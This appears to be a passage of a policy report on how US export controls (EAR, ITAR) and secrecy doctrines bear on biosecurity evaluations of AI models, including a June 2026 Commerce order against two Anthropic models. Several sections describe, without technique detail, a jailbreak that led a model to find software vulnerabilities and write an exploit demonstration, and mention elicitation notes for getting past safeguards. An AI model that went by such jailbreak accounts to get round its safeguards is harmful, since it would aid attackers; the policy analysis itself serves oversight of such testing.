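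The third step is sharing the transcripts, which the company at least has time to sort first. The model got about 114 of the 300 questions wrong, and many of those answers may be free to circulate because it's hard to call a false statement "necessary" for producing anything. An expert's correction in the margin could change that. But a single determination typically takes hours of expert analysis, according to Just Security. At two hours for each of the 300 answers and 40 long tasks, one specialist would need 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, far longer than the evaluation itself.

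Some of the material, such as the 62% and 55% scores, can be shown to all 12 evaluators without sorting. More surprisingly, the elicitation notes may also be shareable with all of them. Notes on getting past a model's safeguards describe how to handle software, not how to produce a pathogen, so they fit the biological entries poorly, even though an attacker might value them more than any single answer. The EAR do have "catch-all" rules that forbid exporting even unlisted information to someone who will use it for a biological weapon. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that these rules apply if the exporter knows of that use, thinks it highly probable or deliberately avoids finding out. Sending notes to a colleague meets none of these conditions.

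The company then reports to an outside tester. Sending the file to an American firm is not an export, but the firm then faces the same problem with its own foreign staff. Sending it to a British government institute is an ordinary export. License Exception GOV in the EAR permits exports, for official use, to a foreign government body or international organization working with the United States or an ally on biodefense or counterproliferation. It offers limited help here, because a British institute often needs no license under the EAR anyway, and the third evaluator, who does need one, is not a government. A foreign recipient also has to control which of its staff see the file, because passing it to an employee of another nationality is a "deemed reexport" under US rules.

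Finally, engineers have to fix the problems the test found. A bare description, such as "the model answers questions about this class of toxin," is enough for some of this work, but to train a filter or a refusal they usually want real examples of the bad output. The engineering team is also likely to be larger and more international than the evaluation team. Bloomfield and colleagues note that one evaluation cycle might therefore need several authorizations from two agencies for different people. Even if the company dropped its three foreign evaluators, it might still need licenses for the engineers.

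### The rule on what Americans may do

Section 744.6 of the EAR regulates activities instead of information. "U.S. persons" must have a license to support the development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world, and support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. CSET notes that the rule applies even when all the information is public. The section also uses a wider definition of "U.S. person", which includes anyone in the country. If the British evaluator works in San Francisco, she is therefore a U.S. person under this section when she types a prompt, although she is still a foreign person under the rules on sharing information when she reads a transcript.

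Bloomfield and colleagues think the section shouldn't cover an evaluator who persuades a model to describe steps toward a weapon, since testing a system is a different activity from developing a weapon. However, the section might seem to cover this if read literally, and they worry that researchers will hold back without a clear statement from BIS. The legal risk looks small, because the rule applies only if the evaluator knows the work could help a weapons effort or has been warned by BIS, and no weapon maker is waiting for the results. But the penalties include prison, so a biologist offered a few weeks of contract work might reasonably decline.

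### Technology control plans

A company can reduce these risks without waiting for the government by adopting a technology control plan, as universities, national laboratories and defense contractors do. This is a written document, usually for one project or facility, that sets out what is controlled, who may see it and how the organization will prevent anyone else from seeing it. With such a plan, a university can run a controlled project in a building with many foreign students, for example by locking one laboratory and restricting one set of files. According to Just Security, a plan for an AI developer would contain logs of everyone's use of internal models, personnel screening, digital and physical security, training in export rules, and regular audits.

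A plan has to be based on an export review. Berkeley Lab's review has three parts. Staff first screen the people, places and purposes involved, including checks against lists of restricted parties. They then classify the item to find out which agency controls it and under which entry. Finally, they get a license if the item needs one.

In the sample evaluation, the nine Americans might run every session that touches on weaponization under the plan. The British and Canadian evaluators could work on ordinary pathogen questions that the company has already checked, and the third non-American evaluator could work on test design, statistics and harmless stand-in tasks. An export officer would read transcripts before anyone moved them between groups.

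Just Security argues that plans like this can substantially reduce the risk without excluding international talent. That is true of a company's workforce as a whole but less true of an evaluation team, because a plan prevents unauthorized releases without authorizing any. If the third evaluator is the team's best virologist, the plan keeps that person away from the transcripts that most need a virologist. A plan also works best when people know in advance what is sensitive. A defense contractor knows which drawings are controlled, but a model can produce a controlled answer in a session where nobody expected one.

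### Faster licenses and safe harbors

Bloomfield and colleagues mainly object that licensing takes longer than companies allow for an evaluation. The State Department currently aims to decide ITAR applications within 60 days, which supports their objection. Both agencies can also issue multiyear authorizations that let a company make repeated transfers to named foreigners, so a company that tests every new model could apply once and plan ahead. This reduces the problem, though a new hire or a new outside tester means another wait. A license also has to specify the information it covers, which nobody can fully do for the output of an untested model.

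OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious. In a submission to the White House in October 2025, it called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations so that AI companies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying each time. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but it could also have avoided this burden by doing less testing.

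Bloomfield and colleagues want the two agencies to start by issuing guidance that confirms genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security and do not need a license under the rule on US persons. The guidance would also explain which licenses suit this work, including multiyear ones, and commit the agencies to expedited review with guaranteed response times. The agencies could do all of this with few resources and without changing a regulation.

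Their larger proposal is a pair of safe harbors, an EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption, under which approved organizations could test with foreign specialists without applying case by case. The conditions might include a list of low-risk countries, staff screening, biosecurity procedures, periodic audits and records kept for government review. In the sample evaluation, the safe harbors would help mostly with ITAR, because the British and Canadian evaluators already need few licenses under the EAR. The third evaluator would benefit only if the agencies put that evaluator's country, which is outside the Australia Group, on the low-risk list. One drawback is that the record-keeping condition would require the company to store its most hazardous transcripts, which it might otherwise have deleted.

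Neither agency appears to have issued guidance or an exemption for AI evaluations by early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers other AI matters. It tightens controls on advanced chips and on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that was never enforced and would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

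The State Department has been rewriting the ITAR, but with arms sales in mind. IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026) describes a package announced in November. The department would try to decide applications within 50 days instead of 60, presume approval for certain complete applications, and create a general license that approves some transfers to trusted governments in advance. A separate October 1 proposal, open for comment until November 30, would revise definitions and move certain items from the Munitions List to Commerce's jurisdiction. On December 3 a senior official said the department hoped to move ahead with the general license within about a month, according to a Reuters report carried by Al Bayan as *أمريكا تتطلع للمضي قدماً في آلية لمنح التراخيص الدفاعية للشركاء* (2026).

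These changes would do little for the sample evaluation. Fifty days is still longer than many evaluations last, and IANS notes that approval is not automatic after that. The official described the general license as a route for less sensitive equipment, so it is unlikely to cover weaponized biological agents. Moving an item to Commerce would help more, because the British and Canadian evaluators could then often see the information without a license. But the State Department says it wants the Munitions List to focus on technology that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, so biological weapons would be an odd item to remove first.

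### Who exports a model's answer

Export law also applies after the evaluation, when the company releases the model and foreigners start using it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending. Just Security reasons that a user in China can't be the exporter, because that user is the recipient. The best candidate is the company that built the model, put it online and gave the user access, at least when one company did all three. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. The company usually can't verify a user's nationality, which it would need to know to determine whether an answer required a license.

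The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel both work, tested whether models produce such answers. Its researchers asked publicly available models from four leading US developers direct questions about several categories of the Munitions List and did not try to get around the safeguards. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had helped the State Department decide which items ITAR covers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

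The institute presents the result as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often models give such answers, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy matters legally because a design that doesn't work is hard to describe as "required" for making a weapon. The institute and its expert judged that the outputs were probably controlled, but the State Department has not ruled on them. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, which is a reasonable precaution but prevents outsiders from repeating the test or disputing the expert's reading.

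If the institute is right about liability, export law gives companies a reason to evaluate their models as well as an obstacle to doing so. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, against their own complaint, that a developer that may be responsible for every controlled answer its model gives to a foreigner should want to know about those answers before release. Strict civil liability strengthens this incentive, because a company that never tested its model is as liable as one that did. Criminal export penalties require willfulness, however, so a record of worrying test results could hurt a company that released the model anyway. Under the nuclear statute, too, testing gives a company the "reason to believe" that can lead to its conviction. How much these rules affect companies' decisions depends on whether they expect enforcement, and neither agency has told them how it will treat a model's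 answers.

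## Where export control stops: published work, free speech and access to models

Export control does not apply to information that the public can already get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes "published" technology and software, meaning unclassified material made available without restrictions on sharing it further. Library copies, talks at open conferences and posts on public websites all count. The exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers if she intends to make it public on acceptance. According to an official question-and-answer guide in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), scientists needed no license to send a paper to a foreign journal unless an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

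The ITAR counterpart, the "public domain," is narrower. It covers information released through libraries, bookstores and open conferences in the United States. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, information released in any other form, presumably including on a website, qualifies only after the responsible government department approves the release.

Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, the ITAR exclusion covers only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, while the EAR exclusion also covers research done outside universities.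 An AI company's biology team that was free to publish its results could therefore do fundamental research under the EAR, but not under the ITAR.

The policy behind this exclusion is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials were worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that the losses were substantial but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to them. The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant.

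NSDD-189 offers an AI company little protection. It covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it contrasts such work with proprietary research. It also forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which include the export control laws. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in the directive soon after it appeared.

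### Publishing can free what an email cannot carry

These exclusions can make it easier to publish evaluation material than to share it privately. If the company in the sample evaluation emails its third foreign evaluator a reference answer on producing a listed toxin, it usually needs a license. If it posted the whole answer key on its website, the answers about natural pathogens would count as published and no longer be subject to the EAR. Commerce has made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, which remain controlled even when posted online. It has made no such exception for pathogens.

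These exclusions don't cover confidential material, so a company that follows the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep question sets private can't use them for those sets. They also don't cover a passage that an author blacks out of a report. She can send a foreign reviewer the version she means to publish, but she may need a license to send the blacked-out passage.

The exclusion allows some kinds of review. A sponsor may check a paper for its own proprietary information or delay it briefly to protect a patent. Researchers may also volunteer their work for US government review, and it still qualifies if they release it in line with the outcome. The exclusion does not list a company's own safety review, so an author who lets a safety team remove a dangerous appendix has probably accepted a restriction, at least on the appendix.

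There are good reasons to exempt published information from export control. A license requirement can't keep foreigners from reading what is in the library, and a ban on publishing would be a prior restraint, like the injunction in the Progressive case. But the exemption depends on whether information is public, not on how dangerous it is. A sensible company won't publish its answer key. The burden falls on a company that wants to show the key to a few vetted foreign experts, because the law makes that harder than either publishing it or showing it to no foreigners.

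### Encryption, bird flu and hacking tools

In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption programs as munitions and told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish one he had written. Bernstein sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme, by then run by Commerce, was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the suit ended without a final ruling on the scheme. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his course, also sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

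Neither case left a binding decision against export licensing. They still help evaluators, because a written reference answer is more obviously speech than a computer program is. The EAR exempt a printed book of encryption source code but cover the same code in electronic form, an odd distinction left over from the dispute.

The Dutch government applied export control to a scientific paper in 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and officials required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the final manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest, got the license and published the paper that June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, reading the European exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeals court set that judgment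 aside in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a license. Fouchier would not have had to apply under the American rule on manuscripts, so the same paper can need a license in one allied country and not in another.

Cyber evaluators have a closer precedent. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed to control tools and technology for "intrusion software," mainly out of concern about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. When Commerce proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also cover the technical details they send to a foreign software maker when they report a flaw. Commerce withdrew the draft. American negotiators then won exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, and in 2021, eight years after the original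 agreement, Commerce adopted a revised rule that gave the researchers most of what they wanted.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export control to the use of an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both running on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

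Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the government. Later accounts, including Anthropic's, identify the Amazon report as the source, though early coverage by SiliconANGLE (2026) had pointed to a British government tester's public remark that his team had built a jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards) within hours.

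On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a particular company privately that it needs a license for exports that had not required one. It had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic required a license to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person," wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

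Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

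Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the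 controls.

Other departments did not review the order before it went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no review was needed because "is informed" letters, unlike license decisions, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

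### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for finding such a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

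It is harder to say what Anthropic was exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Export law fits the weights best, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so controlling them would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its users. The Commerce Department also had no working rule for weights, because it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and announced plans to rescind the rule that May.

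A model's outputs could be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives the outputs, so this theory doesn't depend on whether the model itself has been transferred. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

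The government's position is weakest on access to models. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, inspecting an item releases technology only if the inspection "reveals" technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. The bureau told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not in itself an export, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export control to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

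The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access does give away some of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code overseas is still an export. For users abroad, the government would have to show that the answers amount to sending the model.

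The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the public could subscribe to Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, gave a court the chance to decide some of these questions when it sued on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The claim under the Export Control Reform Act is the stronger, since Lutnick did not rely on the emergency powers law. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The order's withdrawal may have made the case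 moot, although Legion could answer that Lutnick has reserved the right to issue such an order again.

### The case for acting quickly

The order looks more reasonable as an emergency measure than as a reading of the EAR. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and officials turned to export control only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Writing a public rule would have taken months, and publishing the evidence might have taught the jailbreak to others. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Under this pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers.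 The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

The case for the order depends on how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic says it repeated the tests and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the original work and considered it defensive research. If the retests are right, cutting off Fable 5 denied attackers very little.

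Hoefer points out that the existence of eight other models with the same capability matters only if the government is regulating *added* risk, meaning what a model lets an adversary do that other tools don't. If any sensitive capability justifies control, the other models make no difference. Commerce has not said which standard it applied. The second standard is much easier to administer, because officials need to test only one model, but it could cover nearly every frontier model on the market.

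### What one undisclosed test result can now do

Commerce acted on a finding that outsiders could not examine. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, the names of those who had prepared them, and the results for other models. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology statute. Kessler's later answer about "is informed" letters doesn't settle that question, because Lutnick had cited the statute as well as the regulation. The members offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, which would have let someone outside the executive branch check the evidence without publishing the jailbreak.

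After the order, a tester who finds a modest flaw may worry that an official will treat it as grave and shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Developers have a new reason to be selective about outside testers, or to limit by contract whom those testers may tell. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, but it did so while negotiating to have an export order lifted. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary testing process. That may lead more companies to take part, but it also makes the process less voluntary.

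A published standard would reduce the problem. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. The companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so an outside body would need to check how they use it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, which would at least give every developer the same advance notice.

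An order like this one would also disrupt the sample evaluation. Suppose one of the 12 evaluators reported an alarming transcript and Commerce sent the company the same letter. All three foreign evaluators, including the two who need few licenses under the EAR, would lose access to the model, as would any foreign engineers working on the repair. Lutnick's June 26 letter, for example, allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work on Mythos 5 again, but the safeguards that needed fixing were on Fable 5.

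## When harmless pieces become sensitive together

Under the nuclear and export rules, a lawyer mostly decides one item at a time whether the government controls a reference answer or a transcript. But a set of items can reveal something that none of them reveals alone, and American secrecy law deals with this in two ways. Classification by compilation lets an official classify a collection whose parts are all unclassified. The mosaic theory is an argument for withholding one harmless-looking part because an adversary may already hold the others.

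People often treat compilation and mosaic theory as the same idea. For example, a 2019 training slide from the American Society of Access Professionals, whose members handle records requests, is headed "Compilation/Mosaic Theory." But the two rest on different evidence. An official who classifies a compilation can examine the whole collection and point to what it reveals, while an agency that makes a mosaic argument is guessing what information somebody else has.

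### The compilation test

Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, an official may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an "additional association or relationship." That relationship must meet the order's usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it, so a compilation does not qualify just because it is long or convenient.

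The document must show its level, who classified it, when the classification ends and a concise reason that cites a listed subject. It must also show which portions are classified. This is awkward for a compilation because every portion is unclassified, so someone who copies three paragraphs can't tell from the markings whether she has copied the secret. The order doesn't expressly require the official to write down the relationship that makes the portions sensitive together, but nobody else can apply the decision without that note.

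Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, mentions a puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, is a list of 23 locations classified, or a list of 499?

Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, thought officials should avoid the problem by never classifying a compilation of unclassified pieces. He argued that if an adversary can collect the open pieces, classifying the assembled version protects nothing, so at least one key piece has to be secret. He called this the "keystone" principle. He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. The first argument is much stronger than the second, which is weak because the harm in a map of silos comes from how the locations relate to each other and doesn't have to exist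 in any one of them.

The Army came to follow the keystone principle during a lawsuit. A reporter had requested readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. Because an Army regulation described any single unit's ratings as unclassified, the trial judge reasoned that different people could request them unit by unit, and ordered their release. In 1982 an appeals court reversed the decision, relying on sworn statements from generals. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's ratings as Confidential, so people could no longer get them one at a time.

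Quist was writing under an earlier order, and section 1.7(e) now allows what he wanted to forbid. But he accepted that a compilation could be classified if an expert had added something to it, for example by selecting the reliable items from a larger pool. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that he quotes gives two similar kinds of added value: a collection's completeness for its purpose and its status as an official evaluation. A test suite written by specialists has much of this value.

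### The mosaic cases

The mosaic theory developed in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit let the CIA withhold its private attorneys' bills and fee agreements. The court reasoned that a small detail that looks unimportant may help someone piece together others.

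The Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the people and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research program on controlling human behavior. The agency named 59 institutions that consented, but withheld the names of 21 others and of all the individual researchers. The Court agreed that a knowledgeable observer who learned an institution's name could often work out who the researcher was. It added that the CIA's inquiries can reveal its interests, so even a subscription to an obscure technical journal might be worth hiding. It said judges owed great deference to the CIA director, who knew "the whole picture."

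*Sims* is a poor guide to classification, however. The CIA relied on a statute that protects intelligence sources and methods, so it never had to show that it had properly classified the names. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but complained that the majority had let the agency avoid the exemption for classified records, under which courts check the classification. A biology test held by the Commerce Department would not ordinarily involve intelligence sources.

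Later courts have been more willing to reject sweeping claims. The FBI had a policy of withholding all the search slips and processing notes it had created over the previous 25 years while answering requests for investigative files. *Shapiro v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that a judge rejected that policy in 2016. In 2017 the same judge let the FBI withhold particular slips that he considered part of a "complex mosaic" about current operations. The FBI had only a "modest burden" to meet for those slips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017).

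### Pozen's objection

David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of the theory in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He considered it "essentially valid," in the words of an abstract reproduced by Free Government Information, but thought agencies were using it in ways that nobody could falsify. If an agency says that an unknown adversary might combine a record with another unknown record, a requester has no specific claim to disprove. It doesn't help that nobody has combined them yet, because somebody might later.

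In the WNYC Studios interview *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen pointed out that the mosaic theory could cover almost any record, and would therefore attract agencies whose real grounds for secrecy were weak. His worst example was a case in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks instead of looking at the risk in each one. The court accepted this while admitting that it could not see the mosaic. By the time of the interview, requesters had defeated the theory in only one FOIA case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. The judge ordered the release of summary statistics on a type of delayed-notice search warrant, despite the FBI's argument that targets could learn from the pattern.

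The best reply is that the agency usually knows more. Its analysts see the other pieces, and an honest public explanation of the danger might give an adversary the missing piece, as the Court warned in *Sims*. Pozen accepted that judges should defer to the agency, but thought they should still review its claim. Agencies can also explain the danger without revealing it publicly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes them making as full a public record as they can, then giving judges secret statements to read in private. The weakness is that the judge may have no other expert to rely on. According to the guide, courts gave little or no weight to outside opinions, including that of a former ambassador who had personally prepared some of the disputed records.

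Pozen seems right about the burden of proof. As Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory*, nobody disputes the theory as a fact about the world, but the government usually uses it as an argument for secrecy. An agency that wants to rely on it should have to say, at least in private, what it fears the pieces would reveal together.

### Ten topics and three columns

The company in the sample evaluation has no government ties and holds no agency records, so neither doctrine binds it. But it faces the same problem when it decides what to publish. Suppose its 300 questions fall into ten topics, A to J, and its experts rated the difficulty of each topic's questions from 1 to 5. The first three columns of figures come from the company's file. A reader can calculate the last two in a minute.

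| Topic | Questions | Difficulty | Model's score | Questions × difficulty | Correct answers × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 80% | 120 | 96 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 60% | 200 | 120 |
| D | 35 | 3 | 60% | 105 | 63 |
| E | 30 | 4 | 30% | 120 | 36 |
| F | 25 | 3 | 60% | 75 | 45 |
| G | 20 | 2 | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| H | 15 | 5 | 40% | 75 | 30 |
| I | 15 | 3 | 60% | 45 | 27 |
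| J | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40 | 16 |

The fourth column of figures roughly measures how much the testers cared about a topic, since they presumably wrote many hard questions where they were most worried. The fifth roughly measures how much the model could help. Topic C comes first in both, although none of the company's own columns puts it alone at the top. It is third by number of questions, tied with H for difficulty, and in a four-way tie for fourth by score. A single question about C shows only that the topic is on the test. Topic E ties for second in the testers' concern but is sixth in the model's help, so an attacker would know to use a different tool for it.

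The ranking could be wrong. Testers may write many questions on a subject because the answers are easy to grade, and a question can be hard only because it is obscure. Someone who ignored the difficulty ratings would put A first and C third. Still, guessing the ranking takes little effort and draws on specialists' choices, so an attacker without specialists might find it valuable.

If a government laboratory had written this test, the ranking would be the kind of additional relationship section 1.7(e) describes. An official could probably classify the table if she could describe the damage from disclosing it. Quist would have told her to classify the difficulty ratings instead, because they are what the experts added.

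A mosaic claim would be much less convincing. Suppose the company gave the table to CAISI and a reporter requested only the number of questions per topic. CAISI could argue that those numbers would complete the ranking if the other columns ever leaked, but it could make a similar argument about the difficulty ratings or even the 62% total. The request would closely resemble the one for warrant statistics in *Gerstein*.

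### Publishing less of the table

The company could publish only the total, which would reveal nothing about any topic but would also hide what the public most needs to know. Suppose a second model answers 16 fewer questions correctly in topic A and 16 more in topic C, giving it a perfect score on the hardest large topic. Its total is still 186 out of 300, or 62%, so a reader who sees only the total can't distinguish the two models.

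One compromise is to report scores in broad bands of high (70% or more), middle (50% to 69%) and low. C would then share the middle band with D, F and I. This loses little precision for topics with few questions, since the 60% for topic I rests on nine correct answers out of 15 and has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. But the high band would contain A, B and G, which are all easy. That would mislead attackers, but also a health official deciding what to prepare for. Bands also reveal more over time, because readers will notice if C moves up a band with the next model.

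A random sample of 30 questions protects the ranking fairly well. On average, four of them would come from C, but the number could plausibly be anything from one to seven, and the sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing J. The main benefit of the sample is that outsiders can judge the quality of the questions. If reviewers also received the answers to those 30 questions, and 15 of all 300 answers were wrong, the sample would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

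The sample reveals most of the topics, however, and developers can train on the published questions. The company should also publish the same 30 questions every time. If it drew a fresh sample for each of five models, about 123 of the 300 questions would become public, and readers could estimate the size of each topic quite accurately.

### Does AI make the mosaic theory stronger?

Scattered public facts used to have some protection because combining them took time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarizes the Forum's 2025 workshops with nuclear security specialists, who worried that models could combine public data about a civilian nuclear site to infer its layout or weak points. An attacker would then need less expertise and money. The Forum notes that openness about such sites may have been less risky when people had to request documents and piece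 them together by hand.

The paper reports expert judgment and calls its list of capabilities preliminary. It does not measure how much better or faster people combine sources with a model than without one. The 2026 study of novices on computer-based biology tasks is related, but it measured how well people did the tasks, not what they could infer from a set of documents. A direct test would be to give two groups the same public documents, let only one group use a model, and count how many withheld facts each group recovered.

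If the workshop experts are right, AI makes it more likely that harmless pieces become sensitive together, but it also weakens the case for classifying some compilations. Quist considered allowing classification of compilations that take great effort to produce, since secrecy would make an adversary spend the same effort. The Manhattan Project had used 15 person-years of work as a guideline for "substantial" effort. He rejected this exception for work that needs labor but no expertise, and AI strengthens his argument. If a model can redo the collation in a few days, classifying a compilation of public facts delays an adversary by only those few days. AI gives more reason to withhold a piece that is still private, because whoever publishes it has to assume that somebody will combine it with everything already available.

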